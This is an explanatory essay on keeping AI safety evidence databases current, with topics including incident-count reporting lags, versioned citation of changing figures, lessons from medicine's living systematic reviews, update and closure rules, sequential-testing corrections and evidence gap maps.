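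Some additions depend on what an editor happens to be researching. Coverage of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search backwards through the local press, which produced six of the incidents dated 2025. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm happened in a place.

An incomplete year can also make incidents in one category appear to fall. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination had decreased in 2025. The article came out in January 2026 and apparently used data up to October. The decrease may be real, but the count would look low anyway because months were missing and some earlier incidents had not yet been added. This especially affects discrimination, which may take years to come to light.

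An analyst can correct for this by comparing totals taken equally long after each year ended. The 123 for 2023 and the 233 for 2024 were both first-published totals, so editors had had roughly the same time to find incidents from each year. That makes the 89% a reasonable estimate of the increase, and the 56% is probably too low. But the comparison works only if the editors searched equally hard in both years. If they had more help in early 2025, part of the 89% increase comes from the extra searching. The source lines on Stanford's charts give only a year for the data, so they don't show whether the two totals were taken after the same interval. Anyone who uses this method should explain it, since most readers will assume that both totals are current.

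*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* includes a statistical model of reporting delays, which uses the gap between events and reports to reconstruct when incidents happened. The AI Incident Database's "reporting lag" chart covers the time until the first report but omits the further delay before editors create an entry. If a local newspaper covered a fake video one day after it appeared and an editor found the article six months later, the chart would show a lag of one day. A correction based only on that chart would leave out the six-month delay.

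To measure the second delay, analysts need the date editors created each entry. Atherton and McGregor include this date in a template for editors' notes, but the note is optional. If the database published this date for every incident, anyone could estimate how incomplete the latest year is.

### A count of reports is not a rate of harm

Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three things that can raise the number of recorded incidents: more media attention, more use of AI and more harm per use. If robotaxis have 20 incidents in 10 million miles one year and 30 incidents in 20 million miles the next, incidents have risen by half but the rate per mile has fallen by a quarter.

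*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to measure use directly. For autonomous vehicles, it takes the miles driven from California's motor vehicle department. Deepfakes have no such record, so it estimates the number of people using deepfake software from the GitHub stars of the main open-source projects. Stars are a much weaker measure of use than miles, because they show that people liked or bookmarked a project, and a single user can make thousands of deepfakes.

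The same work uses Google search trends to adjust for public attention. This helps when attention causes more reporting, but a serious incident also causes more searches. Adjusting for attention could then hide part of a real increase in harm.

The OECD's simpler measure, incidents as a share of AI news events, also needs a date. OECD (2026) described the share as stable in a January conference talk, while a note on the OECD monitor's page describes it as having fallen. Both descriptions could have been true when the team wrote them.

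### Monthly figures beside yearly ones

Stanford's 2026 chapter also reports that the OECD's monitor reached 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* puts these figures next to the AI Incident Database's 362 for 2025 and describes a similar pattern. Both series rose, so the description is fair about direction. But the OECD figures are monthly and the 362 is for a whole year, so a reader who misses the word "monthly" might think the two databases nearly agree. The OECD's average would come to about 3,900 incidents a year, almost 11 times the AI Incident Database's total.

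Multiplying a monthly count by 12 doesn't make the OECD and AI Incident Database figures comparable. The OECD collects incidents automatically, while the AI Incident Database reviews them manually, and that difference could explain most of the gap.

The figure also depends on the filter. Stanford's link to the monitor selects only incidents. On its methodology page, the OECD gives an average of 30 incidents and hazards a day, or about 900 a month. A writer who called all of these "incidents" would report a total almost three times Stanford's.

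Stanford's link stores the filter and the dates, from February 2020 to February 2026, so anyone can repeat the search. But they may not get the same numbers, because the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and is relabelling older entries with the new one, which may change even the early years of Stanford's chart.

### How to cite a changing figure

1. **Name the version, or the date you looked.** For a figure from another publication, also name the edition it came from.
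2. **Save a snapshot.** Keep the data file as well as an archived copy of the page, because many charts load their data separately and may be blank in the archive.
3. **Cite the underlying entry.** For a claim about one event, Atherton and McGregor ask researchers to cite both the incident's page and the reports they used.
4. **State the filter.** "Incidents dated 2025, excluding hazards" is enough for most purposes.
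5. **Check again before reprinting.** If the figure has changed, either replace every number in the calculation from the new snapshot or keep all the old ones with their date.

Our World in Data provides most of this information in the full citation it suggests for the incident chart, which includes the AI Incident Database, the AI Index, the retrieval date and an archived copy of the page. It also suggests a short version for charts, "AI Incident Database via AI Index (2025)", which omits the retrieval date. A reader could also mistake 2025 for the last year of data, when the series ends in 2024.

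The retrieval date can matter within a single month. The Index came out on 13 April 2026, but on 17 April Our World in Data's page still had the previous edition's data. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) has a record dated 24 April for the new series, which runs to 2025. A citation to "Our World in Data, April 2026" could therefore refer to either edition's data.

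A journalist who needs one number before a deadline may not have the few minutes this procedure takes. If there is no time for the rest, the version or date is the part to keep, so that a later reader at least knows which snapshot to look for.

### When the link no longer leads to the figure

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or changed. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of the web pages in its sample from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Changed pages are harder to notice. In *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones and colleagues compared web pages cited in scientific articles with archived copies from around the time of the citation and found that more than three quarters had changed.

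That study covered web pages in general, and some of the changes probably didn't affect the cited facts. But a living evidence database is meant to change, so a link to its front page will almost certainly lead to different figures after a year. Software that checks for broken links won't detect this, because the page still loads.

### Making an old query repeatable

Database keepers can solve most of this problem for their readers. In 2015 a working group of the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, recommended a method for citing data that change. The keepers give an identifier to the search that produced a figure, and make sure anyone can rerun it on the data as they stood at the time.

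The method starts with the records. Editors never overwrite or delete one. When they change a record, they close the old row with a date and time and add a new row. An imaginary tracker might contain these rows:

| Incident | Year of incident | Row added | Row closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 10 January 2025 | 3 March 2025 |
| A | 2023 | 3 March 2025 | |
| B | 2024 | 20 January 2025 | |
| C | 2024 | 15 April 2025 | |
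| D | 2024 | 2 May 2025 | |

To count the 2024 incidents as they stood on 1 February 2025, a program takes the rows that editors had added by then and not yet closed. It finds two incidents, A and B. On 1 June the same search finds three, B, C and D. Anyone who sees both totals can also find out that they differ because an editor moved A to 2023 and added C and D.

When a reader cites a result, the system stores the query (the exact search, including its filters) and the time it ran. It sorts the results in a fixed order and stores a checksum, a short code calculated from the sorted results that will almost certainly change if even one character in them does. Without the sorting, the same rows in a different order would give a different checksum. The system also gives the stored query a permanent identifier, such as a DOI, which leads to a page describing the data. Years later, someone can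 rerun the query, calculate the checksum again and confirm that the results are identical.

The alternative is to save a complete copy of the database every time someone cites it. That is simpler for a small database but wasteful for a large one, and the copy doesn't record which filter the writer used.

Many AI safety databases are small enough to be spreadsheets. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, for example, distributes its AI Risk Database through Google Sheets and OneDrive. Its maintainers could apply the method by adding two columns to record when they added each row and when they closed it. A short script could then filter the sheet to the rows current on any date, save the result as a plain text file and calculate a checksum. A free repository such as Zenodo can store the file and issue a DOI.

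Google Sheets' version history isn't a substitute, because people with view-only access can't open it and its versions have no permanent identifiers to cite.

The storage would cost almost nothing for fewer than 2,000 risks. Preserving old values consistently is harder, because it is easy to type over a spreadsheet cell and erase the old value without any error message. The keepers could prevent this by blocking direct edits and making all changes through a form or script. A small team that finds this too much work could use numbered monthly snapshots instead, which are accurate enough for nearly all citations.

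If the maintainers have to remove a victim's name, they must also delete it from the old rows, and the checksums for any results that included it will no longer match. A dated note of the removal would keep later readers from suspecting tampering.

### When the reader is an AI assistant

Many people now get figures from an AI assistant instead of opening the database. An assistant that answers from its training data may repeat whichever figure appeared most often in that data. That figure may be outdated, because older figures have had more time to spread.

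In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers. The study shows that assistants sometimes give outdated answers, but it didn't test figures from research databases, so we can't infer from it how often they give outdated incident counts.

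In its guidance for assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks them to check its pages for exact counts and to prefer those pages to copies on other sites, dashboards built by others, and its own older pages. When answering questions about government policy documents, assistants should give the date of the snapshot if one is available. They should also distinguish reported incidents from risks that are only predicted, since the two are easy to confuse when an assistant combines several databases in one answer.

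Guidance like this is easy to write, but it only works if assistants find and follow it. An assistant that can't browse the web can't check whether a figure is current. Even one that follows the guidance could take a wrong number from a current page, such as MIT's Version 4 announcement, which gives two totals. Database maintainers could help by publishing the latest total, its date and its version in a small file that software can read without interpreting prose.

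Checking the live page can also give the wrong answer to a question about the past. Suppose a user asks whether an article from April 2025 was right to report 233 incidents for 2024. An assistant that checks only the current database may find a higher number and call the article wrong. The assistant needs the snapshot from April 2025, so MIT's guidance would be more useful if it also included directions for finding old versions.

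### One claim, written twice

A careless writer might put the 2025 finding like this:

> AI harms rose 56% last year, according to Stanford.

"Last year" will be wrong as soon as the calendar changes. "Harms" turns a count of recorded events into a measure of damage, and a reader who wants to check the figure has no database or totals to look up. A careful version needs more words, but it will still be accurate after the database changes:

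Stanford's AI Index reported in April 2025 that the AI Incident Database had recorded 149 incidents for 2023 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 56%. The database includes only incidents that people found in public reports, and its editors are still adding incidents from both years.

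## Choosing how often to update and when to stop

Readers can cope with changing figures as long as somebody is still maintaining them, but the maintainers of many living databases stop updating them without telling readers. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine, where researchers have counted how many of the promised updates to living reviews appeared.

### How medicine's living reviews have fared

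In *The life and death of living systematic reviews*, Akl, El Khoury and colleagues (2023) searched for living reviews up to April 2021 and found 76, with 279 versions in total. The median review had two versions, and the most updated had 19.

A review with two versions may never have been updated, because a protocol (a plan published before the review itself) and a first version would count as two. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews*, which gives the same totals, divides the 279 versions into 31 protocols, 64 first versions, 138 partial updates and 46 full updates.

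Of the 76 reviews, 19 had both a planned update interval and at least one update. Eight of those 19 (42%) had gone more than three times their planned interval without a new version. Under the survey's protocol, *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, a review loses its living status at that point. None of the 76 reviews had a retirement notice in its latest version.

The 42% comes from only 19 reviews, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 67%. The figure also leaves out every review that had a schedule but was never updated, so it probably understates the problem.

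While they were still publishing, teams typically kept close to schedule. The median interval between updates was 1.12 times the planned one, so a team that planned to update every three months took about three months and ten days. A record of punctual updates is therefore weak evidence that a review is still active.

Later counts are similar. Heron and colleagues found that authors had updated only 34 of 97 living reviews on Covid by November 2022, though some of the others were still new. A 2025 follow-up to the survey of 76 reviews added 92 more, for a total of 168. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the follow-up again found that teams took very different approaches to timing updates.

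### What went wrong at Cochrane

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, helped pioneer living reviews, so its record during the pandemic is a good test of the method. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined all 25 of the organisation's living reviews on Covid as they stood in June 2023. Thirteen had never received an update, eight had received one, and only four had received more than one.

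De Silva and colleagues also checked how much evidence the reviews lacked. They compared the 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still in living mode with a list of randomised trials kept for Australia's Covid guidelines. The reviews were missing 119 of the 241 relevant trials, and only one review was missing none.

Sixty-nine of the missing trials, with over 22,000 participants, came out after the latest version of the review. Another 49, with over 14,000 participants, came out while a finished review was waiting for publication. Only one was available before the search. The searches therefore worked well, but about 40% of the missing evidence appeared during the publication process.

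Cochrane's publication process became much slower during the pandemic. It published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but published none of the 13 later submissions that quickly. Most AI safety databases don't have to wait for a journal editor.

The other causes could affect any database. In interviews, six authors who worked on 14 of the reviews described losing their funding, returning to their normal jobs and having too many search results to screen. One team retired its review of diagnostic tests because new studies repeated earlier work without improving the answer.

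Most of the interviewed authors thought their conclusions were still correct even though their searches were out of date. They may have been right, since extra trials often confirm earlier findings, but readers had no way to check. Of the 12 reviews with updates, six reported that their conclusions had changed in the latest version, two reported no change, and four didn't report either way. These reviews aren't a fair sample, because some teams publish an update only when the conclusions change, but they show that such changes were not rare.

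Twenty of the 25 reviews were still labelled as living. De Silva and colleagues warn that "zombie" reviews, which are living in name only, could make readers distrust the active ones too. Only one team, reviewing the antiviral drug Paxlovid, gave readers a way to see studies found after publication, through a public spreadsheet. Any AI safety database could do the same.

The pandemic was an unusual case because its urgency faded so quickly, but it produced at least one clear success. The Pan American Health Organization started a living review of Covid treatments in April 2020 with 44 studies, and after 48 updates it covered 924 randomised trials. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a living review needs enough institutional support to meet its goals.

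### Deciding whether a topic needs a living database

Some living reviews may fail because they should never have been living reviews. Cochrane's guidance gives three conditions for a living review: the question is a priority for people making decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new evidence is likely to appear.

In *Compliance with existing standards*, Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues checked 23 Cochrane living reviews and a random sample of 23 other living reviews against these conditions. Ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met all three, and none of the others did. They counted only what was explicitly reported, so some teams may have had good reasons they didn't write down. But only 10 of the 46 reviews had been cited in clinical guidelines, which suggests many were not informing the decisions they were meant for.

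Most topics in AI safety easily meet the second and third conditions. The first is harder to judge, because keepers can always imagine that a regulator might want their data. A stricter version would require keepers to name a person or organisation that will use the next update, and to ask what that user would do differently if it never came out. If nobody can answer, an ordinary dated review takes less work and won't appear to be maintained after updates have stopped.

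### Three rules for updating

The simplest rule is to publish an update at a fixed interval, such as every few months, whatever the searches find. Readers then know when to expect a new version and can see when one is late. But the team has to publish even when nothing important has changed, and the schedule can be hard to keep. Six of Cochrane's Covid reviews had updates scheduled every four to six months, but only one of the six teams kept to the schedule.

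Updating more often doesn't guarantee that a review is complete. For *The evolution and adaptation of evidence synthesis during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Corrin and Kennedy (2024) interviewed a Canadian reviewer whose team had repeated its search three days before publishing on a Friday. By Monday, someone had written to point out three studies the team had missed.

Under a **trigger** rule, the team searches on a schedule but revises the review only if the new evidence could change its findings. GALENOS, which runs living reviews on mental health, works this way. *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis* (Siafis, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2023), the plan for its review of a new type of drug, commits the team to assessing new evidence every three months. The team starts an update if the evidence is likely to make a substantial difference, for instance to the direction,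 size or precision of an effect. Otherwise, it gives priority to the project's other reviews.

Updating a review only when important new evidence appears saves work for a team with several reviews to maintain, but readers can't tell whether a long silence means the team found nothing important or stopped looking. It is also hard to judge which evidence is important. A study that seems too small to matter may be the fourth such study in a year, and together the four could change the result. Teams should therefore judge all the evidence that has built up since the last version, not only the latest batch.

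**Short alerts between major updates.** During the pandemic, the journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a brief alert when new studies left a review's conclusions unchanged and a major update when the conclusions changed. It had published eight alerts for its review of masks by September 2022. The major update that followed in 2023 had "Final Update" in its title, so readers knew the review had ended.

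| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Readers know when an update is due | The team spends time on updates that change little |
| Trigger | The team revises only when it matters | Silence could mean no news or no searches |
| Alerts and major updates | Readers learn that somebody has checked, even if nothing changed | Somebody has to write and publish every alert |

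The third rule suits most AI safety databases best, because an alert can be one dated line on a web page, such as "Searched on 1 June, found four new papers, conclusions unchanged." That line takes a minute to write after the search and removes the main disadvantage of a trigger. When a tracker adds entries every week, readers can see that it is active, so its keepers need the rule mainly for the conclusions they draw from the data.

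A team can also combine the rules by setting a maximum gap between updates. A database that others rely on needs an update whenever its conclusions change, and at least one a year even if they don't. One team in an earlier pilot of living reviews planned instead to republish when its conclusions changed, but no more than once a year.

### The International AI Safety Report's Key Updates

The International AI Safety Report uses something close to the third rule. One of its two Key Updates in late 2025 covered AI capabilities and their implications for risk, and the other covered technical safeguards and risk management.

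This arrangement let the writers report large changes in capabilities months before the next edition, without asking the whole panel to revise every chapter.

A Key Update presents new findings on selected topics but, unlike an alert in *Annals*, doesn't tell readers whether the rest of the report is still accurate. A policymaker reading the first edition's chapter on privacy in December 2025 had no easy way to know whether the writers still stood by it. A one- or two-page table giving each chapter a label, such as "still current", "partly out of date" or "replaced by the Key Update", would have solved this problem.

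The timing was also uneven. Readers waited about nine months after the first edition for an update, then received two updates and a new edition within four months. If the writers had set a trigger for updates in advance, such as a specified rise in the best score on a major test, readers could have judged whether the first update came on time.

### The statistical cost of looking again and again

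Frequent updates create a further problem if the team tests for a significant effect each time. If a safety training method has no effect, a single test at the usual threshold still has a 5% chance of finding one. Testing again after adding new data raises the chance that at least one test will find an effect that isn't there.

The chance of at least one false positive across the two tests is about 8%. It would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, if the tests were independent, but the second test includes the data from the first, so their results are correlated. With equal amounts of new data each time, the chance rises to about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. If a team kept testing forever as data accumulated, it would be certain to find a "significant" effect eventually, even if no effect existed.

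The risk depends on how much data each update adds as well as on the number of tests. If a review already contains 50 studies and each monthly update adds one small study, the result barely changes and an extra test adds little risk. The risk is greatest early in a review, when each new study may double the data. Many questions in AI safety are at this stage.

Natarajan and colleagues list four proposed corrections: the law of the iterated logarithm, Shuster's method, trial sequential analysis and sequential meta-analysis. The last two also reduce the risk of missing a real effect and allow for differences between studies. A review of 51 studies of such methods found that trial sequential analysis was by far the most common, but no method was best in every situation.

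In trial sequential analysis, the team first estimates how much data it needs for a reliable answer, just as it would choose the sample size for a single trial. It then sets a threshold that starts very strict and relaxes as the data approach that amount. In a common version with one test halfway and another at the end, the z-score has to exceed about 2.96 at the halfway point and 1.97 at the end, instead of 1.96 both times. In the earlier withdrawal example, the three invented studies of refusal training had a combined z-score of about 2.7. If they contained only half the data needed, the team would have had to keep waiting, and would not have announced a result that depended on one faulty study.

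Despite these advantages, a Cochrane expert panel advised against using such corrections routinely. The corrections came from clinical trials, where the organisers decide when to test the data and can stop recruiting patients once the result is clear. Reviewers control neither the number of new studies nor their timing. A correction could also lead two teams with the same ten studies to different conclusions because one had tested the data ten times and the other only once.

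Whether a review needs a correction depends on its purpose. Natarajan and colleagues cite work concluding that a team doesn't need one if it only wants to present the best current evidence. It may need one if a result automatically leads to a decision, such as paying for a drug or ending the review. Most AI safety databases only present evidence, so their maintainers can publish the estimate with its confidence interval without announcing that a result has "become significant".

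The same problem can arise less obviously when somebody checks whether AI progress has sped up each time a new model joins a leaderboard. They are repeatedly testing the same growing dataset, and sooner or later a few strong models in a row will look like an acceleration. Publishing an update whenever the evidence moves sharply can make this worse, because part of a sharp movement is often chance. The team could wait for one more batch of results before changing a headline conclusion, unless a delay would be dangerous.

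### Who does the work and who pays

In *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (2019), Millard, Synnot and colleagues followed six pilot reviews and asked the teams to record their work each month. The teams screened between three and 300 records a month. Review authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours on each review, depending on the number of records and whether the team was republishing the review that month.

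If every month took 32 hours, the upper end of the range, the work would add up to nearly ten working weeks a year. That figure covers only the authors' time. For the Cochrane reviews, librarians and other search specialists spent another 30 minutes to six hours a month, and managing editors spent up to three and a half hours.

Five of the six reviews had some funding for staff. The teams were enthusiastic, but they had volunteered for something new, and the monthly records covered less than a year. The pilot shows that a motivated team can start a living review, but not whether the team will still want to work on it in year four. Participants were already worried about the lack of long-term resources during the pilot.

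AI tools can reduce screening, the most repetitive part of the job. In a test that Natarajan and colleagues describe, GPT-4o found all the studies that people later confirmed as eligible, and in simulation it cut screening work by 65–85%. On another platform, people had to screen only 36% of the records on average. These reductions matter most to a team with 300 records a month and help little if a team has three, because most of its work is then deciding what the evidence means, answering complaints and correcting old entries.

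AI safety databases often depend on very few people. The AI Incident Database would probably continue if its lead editor left, but its yearly totals could fall sharply, and readers might mistake the drop for a decline in incidents. Maintainers can prepare by training a second editor and publishing editing hours alongside the totals.

Maintenance is hard to fund because grants usually pay for something new, and a database's launch attracts more attention than its fifth year of corrections. Funders could set aside part of the first grant for maintenance and closure. A team can estimate the maintenance work before it promises a "living" database. For example, 20 hours a month for three years comes to 720 hours. If nobody will pay for that work, it is more honest to publish a single dated edition.

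### When an AI database stops

Even large, popular databases can close. Meta's site Papers with Code linked machine learning papers to their code and collected models' scores on thousands of tests. It shut down in July 2025, and Meta redirected its address to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, introduced a page of trending papers as a successor.

The team had regularly released the site's data publicly, including the tables of scores, so copies survive. The copies matter because a page of popular new papers can't replace a record of old results. But a link to a leaderboard in a 2023 article no longer leads there, so the reader has to know that the archived files exist and search them for the right table.

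Smaller projects tend to end more quietly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 and kept a public spreadsheet of the research it summarised. Regular issues stopped in 2022. The spreadsheet is still a good guide to research from those years, but someone who searches it for a more recent topic will find nothing and could wrongly conclude that nobody has studied the topic.

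### How to close a database

Closing a database takes much less work than maintaining one, but it has to happen while somebody is still there to do it.

1. **Set the criteria in advance.** Heron and colleagues advise teams to state the conditions for ending a living review in its protocol. Only about a quarter of Cochrane's Covid reviews gave any. Natarajan and colleagues suggest several possible criteria, including stable evidence, a long period without important new studies, falling demand and the loss of funding or staff. For a leaderboard, another good reason is that the best models pass nearly every task.
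2. **Post a dated notice.** It should appear at the top of every page, because many readers arrive through a search engine and never see the front page. It should give the date of the last search, the reason for closing and the number of entries still waiting for review.
3. **Save a final snapshot.** The keepers should deposit the data, the changelog, the taxonomy and the editing rules in a public repository that issues a DOI, with a licence that lets somebody else continue the work. A website can disappear when nobody renews its address.
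4. **Name a successor or redirect the links.** Each old entry should lead to the matching entry in the new database, or to its archived copy if there is no match. If the successor uses different inclusion rules, the notice should warn readers not to join the two sets of totals.

A notice for an imaginary tracker might read:

> This tracker closed on 1 March 2027 because its funding ended. We last searched for incidents on 12 February 2027, and 34 submissions were still waiting for review. Later corrections and retractions will not appear here. The final data are in the archive linked below. No other database has taken over this work.

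Under GALENOS's plans, when a review has enough evidence from different kinds of study, such as trials in people and experiments on animals, a group of experts meets to weigh it together. Kennett, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) plan in *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* to take the review out of living mode if the experts think that it has fulfilled its aims and that new evidence is unlikely to change the results. The experts can also end living mode for some outcomes and continue it for others. An AI safety database could likewise close one category, such as incidents with a discontinued product, and keep the rest open.

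The weakness of this plan is that living mode continues by default if the experts don't meet. If researchers lose interest in a treatment, there may never be enough evidence to call a meeting, and the team could go on searching every three months even though nobody is running new studies. The team could prevent this by promising two years of updates and then closing the review unless it finds a good reason to renew it.

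Abandoned databases need a different safeguard, because a team that has stopped working on one won't post a notice saying so. In 2016 Cochrane proposed labelling every review "Up to date", "Update pending" or "No update planned", but it never introduced the system, and review authors would have had to choose the labels themselves. A website can do part of this automatically. If a team promises monthly updates and three months pass without one, a short program can replace "living" with "last updated on 4 May", then remove the warning when updates resume.

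## Checking how a database shapes research priorities

The value of maintaining a database depends partly on whether it changes anyone's work. Page views and citations show that people have seen it, but not that anyone chose a different project because of it. A database could change research in at least four ways.

| Route | Example | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Showing gaps | A researcher notices an empty category and starts a project on it | Project plans that name the gap, and faster growth there than in similar topics |
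| Preventing duplication | A team finds that others have already answered its question | Fewer repeats of settled work once the answer is public |
| Supplying categories | A funder divides its grants under the database's headings | Calls or agendas that use the headings, and different grants as a result |
| Creating a target | A company trains its models to climb a leaderboard | Scores that rise faster on the published test than on fresh tasks of other kinds |

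Medicine has the best evidence on gaps and duplication, because researchers there have counted the trials that came before and after a review.

### Trials that continued after the answer was known

Surgeons used the drug aprotinin to reduce bleeding in heart operations. In 2005 Fergusson and colleagues collected 64 randomised trials of it from 1987 to 2002 and recalculated the combined result after adding each one. According to *Redundant trials can be prevented* (Kim and Hasford, 2020), the result had settled by the 12th trial, published in 1992. The odds ratio was 0.25, so the drug cut the odds of needing a blood transfusion to a quarter. If half of untreated patients needed a transfusion, a fifth of treated patients would.

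Researchers published 52 more trials, and the upper end of the confidence interval never again rose above 0.65, well below the 1.0 that would mean no effect. These later trials placed nearly 3,000 more patients in control groups (*The ethics of future trials*), where they went without a treatment known to reduce bleeding.

Many of the researchers apparently hadn't looked at earlier work. On average, they cited 20% of the relevant earlier trials. Only seven of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the median size.

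The strongest argument that living reviews save effort is that one could have shown the pooled result in 1992. But Rosén (2009) points out in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* that while the drug's effect on blood loss was probably clear by then, its effect on deaths was not. In 2008 a large trial, BART, reported that patients on aprotinin were about 50% more likely to die than patients on one of two alternative drugs. Aprotinin left the market, though surgeons have since resumed using it for high-risk patients.

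More small trials wouldn't have revealed the danger. Rosén checked 51 small trials and found that none was large enough to detect a difference in deaths. The largest study, with 1,784 patients, was not properly randomised, which may be why some later researchers left it out. A database that calls a topic "settled" therefore has to specify which outcome is settled. The label "settled for blood loss, unknown for deaths" would have discouraged repeat trials and made clear that patients needed a trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths.

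The reviews may have helped bring that trial about. David Henry, an author of the review that Rosén criticised, wrote in a reply printed with Rosén's article that two of his co-authors had helped plan and run BART, and that the trial owed a lot to the published meta-analyses.

### Whether researchers act on what a review tells them

Follow-up studies suggest that researchers' ignorance of earlier work is only part of the problem, so publishing a review may not solve it. A review in 2000 examined ways to prevent the pain of injecting propofol, an anaesthetic. It questioned the need for more trials to find another treatment and set out what researchers should study instead. Researchers then ran 136 more trials, of which only 36% followed its advice closely enough to be clinically relevant, and the number of trials per year did not fall. Yet 73% of the new trials cited the review, according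 to Ker and Roberts in *Exploring redundant research into the effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding*.

Ker and Roberts found the same pattern for tranexamic acid, another drug that reduces bleeding. Of the trial reports they could check, 62% cited a review. As the evidence that the drug worked became more precise, researchers started more trials each year. In 60% of reports, they said they ran the trial because they were unsure whether the result applied to other patients, such as those having a different operation. Only 4% of the trials seemed to happen because researchers didn't know about the earlier work.

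Some of this repetition was reasonable. The trials taken together had settled the question by March 2001, and 98 more followed, but the well-conducted trials alone didn't settle it until November 2008. Ker and Roberts conclude that poor-quality trials cause more waste than a failure to read reviews. But they relied on the reasons researchers gave in print, and researchers don't admit in a journal that they chose an easy trial with a predictable result to get a quick publication.

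A review that finds no eligible studies can have a much clearer effect. In 2004 a review of tranexamic acid for injured patients found no eligible trials. It led to CRASH-2, a trial with 20,211 patients, which showed that the drug reduces deaths. But Ian Roberts worked on both the review and the trial, so a database keeper has less reason to be confident that strangers will fill the gaps a database reveals.

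A review's influence also depends on when researchers consult it. Kim and Hasford describe a 2005 survey in which 24 researchers answered questions about their trials, which were later included in Cochrane reviews. Eleven had known of the relevant Cochrane review when they designed their trial, and only two had used it. By contrast, about half of 48 trials funded by a British programme had used a review to plan details such as the sample size. The two groups of trials differ, but the comparison suggests that a funding application is a good time to ask about earlier evidence.

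Redundant trials remain a problem. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* counted 775 redundant trials on heart attacks in mainland China and none in the United States. It estimated that the trials in China may have led to 1,091 avoidable deaths.

### Evidence gap maps and the funders who use them

An evidence gap map is a table that shows how many studies exist on each part of a subject. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Campbell Collaboration, a network that reviews research on social policy, makes one. The rows are usually interventions and the columns outcomes. Researchers search for studies and screen them as they would for a systematic review, then place each one in the matching cell. Readers can click on a cell to see its studies.

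An imaginary map for AI safety might look like this, with the number of studies in each cell:

| Method | Fewer harmful answers | Fewer refusals of harmless requests | Still works after someone retrains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | 40 | 12 | 3 |
| A separate filter on its answers | 25 | 9 | 0 |

Retraining a model doesn't change a separate filter, so the cell with no studies isn't a real gap. The cell with three studies may be a better place to spend money. A map also shows only how many studies there are, not what they found. The 40 studies in the first cell could all be weak or contradict one another.

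*The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* (White, 2021) describes how funders have used these maps. IMMANA, a research programme on agriculture and nutrition, required applicants to justify proposed studies with reference to a map. Porticus, a charitable foundation, compared its child protection grants with a map to see which supported work already backed by evidence. It then paid to evaluate, in African countries, a programme whose evidence all came from the United States. A map of homelessness research had 264 studies but only 21 reviews, so the centre that commissioned it paid for three more reviews.

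A gap in the evidence is rarely the only reason for choosing a research topic. One research programme mapped 73 evidence maps in international development and found none on transport and only one each on energy and economic policy. After consulting the British government, the programme chose transport, disability and access to justice. Disability was of more interest than energy because the government was about to host a disability summit.

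White ran the Campbell Collaboration and chose the examples, so they show that funders can use maps but not how often they do. In every case, the organisation that paid for the map had already planned a use for it. Most AI safety databases are published in the hope that funders will find a use for them later. Their keepers could make that more likely by asking one funder which decision the next release should inform.

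### What a low count means

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects mentions of risks in published frameworks, not studies of how to reduce those risks. It sorts these mentions into 24 subdomains, some with far more entries than others, which makes it look like a gap map. But a low count could mean that people have neglected a serious risk, that they considered it and thought it minor, or that its name is too new to appear in older frameworks. Frameworks also borrow from one another, so a high count may partly reflect copying.

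MIT has since asked experts directly, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Alexander Saeri and 187 co-authors. This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the 24 risks and judged that five had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes even if people take practical steps to reduce them.

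The table compares some of these judgements with the shares that Slattery and colleagues reported for the repository's first release in 2024.

| Risk | Documents that mentioned it | Among the experts' five |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | No |
| Loss of privacy | 61% | No |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 59% | No |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 54% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 37% | Yes |
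| Inequality and worse jobs | 34% | Yes |
| Environmental harm | 32% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 20% | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics | 12% | No |

None of the three most frequently mentioned risks is among the experts' five. A funder who treated the repository's most mentioned risks as the most urgent would miss most of the experts' concerns. Funding only the least mentioned risks would work little better, since they include AI welfare, which is mentioned in 2% of the documents and isn't among the five either.

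The two columns measure different things, so neither can be used to correct the other. Discrimination can harm many people without being catastrophic, so an expert can consider it urgent while giving it a low chance of disaster. The experts also answered a year or more after the first release, when AI systems were much more capable.

Competitive dynamics isn't among the five risks in the table, but it is among the five from which experts expected the most severe harm over the next five years, according to Noetel (2026), one of the study's authors. Its count may be low because many frameworks list harms, and a race between companies is a cause of harm rather than a harm itself.

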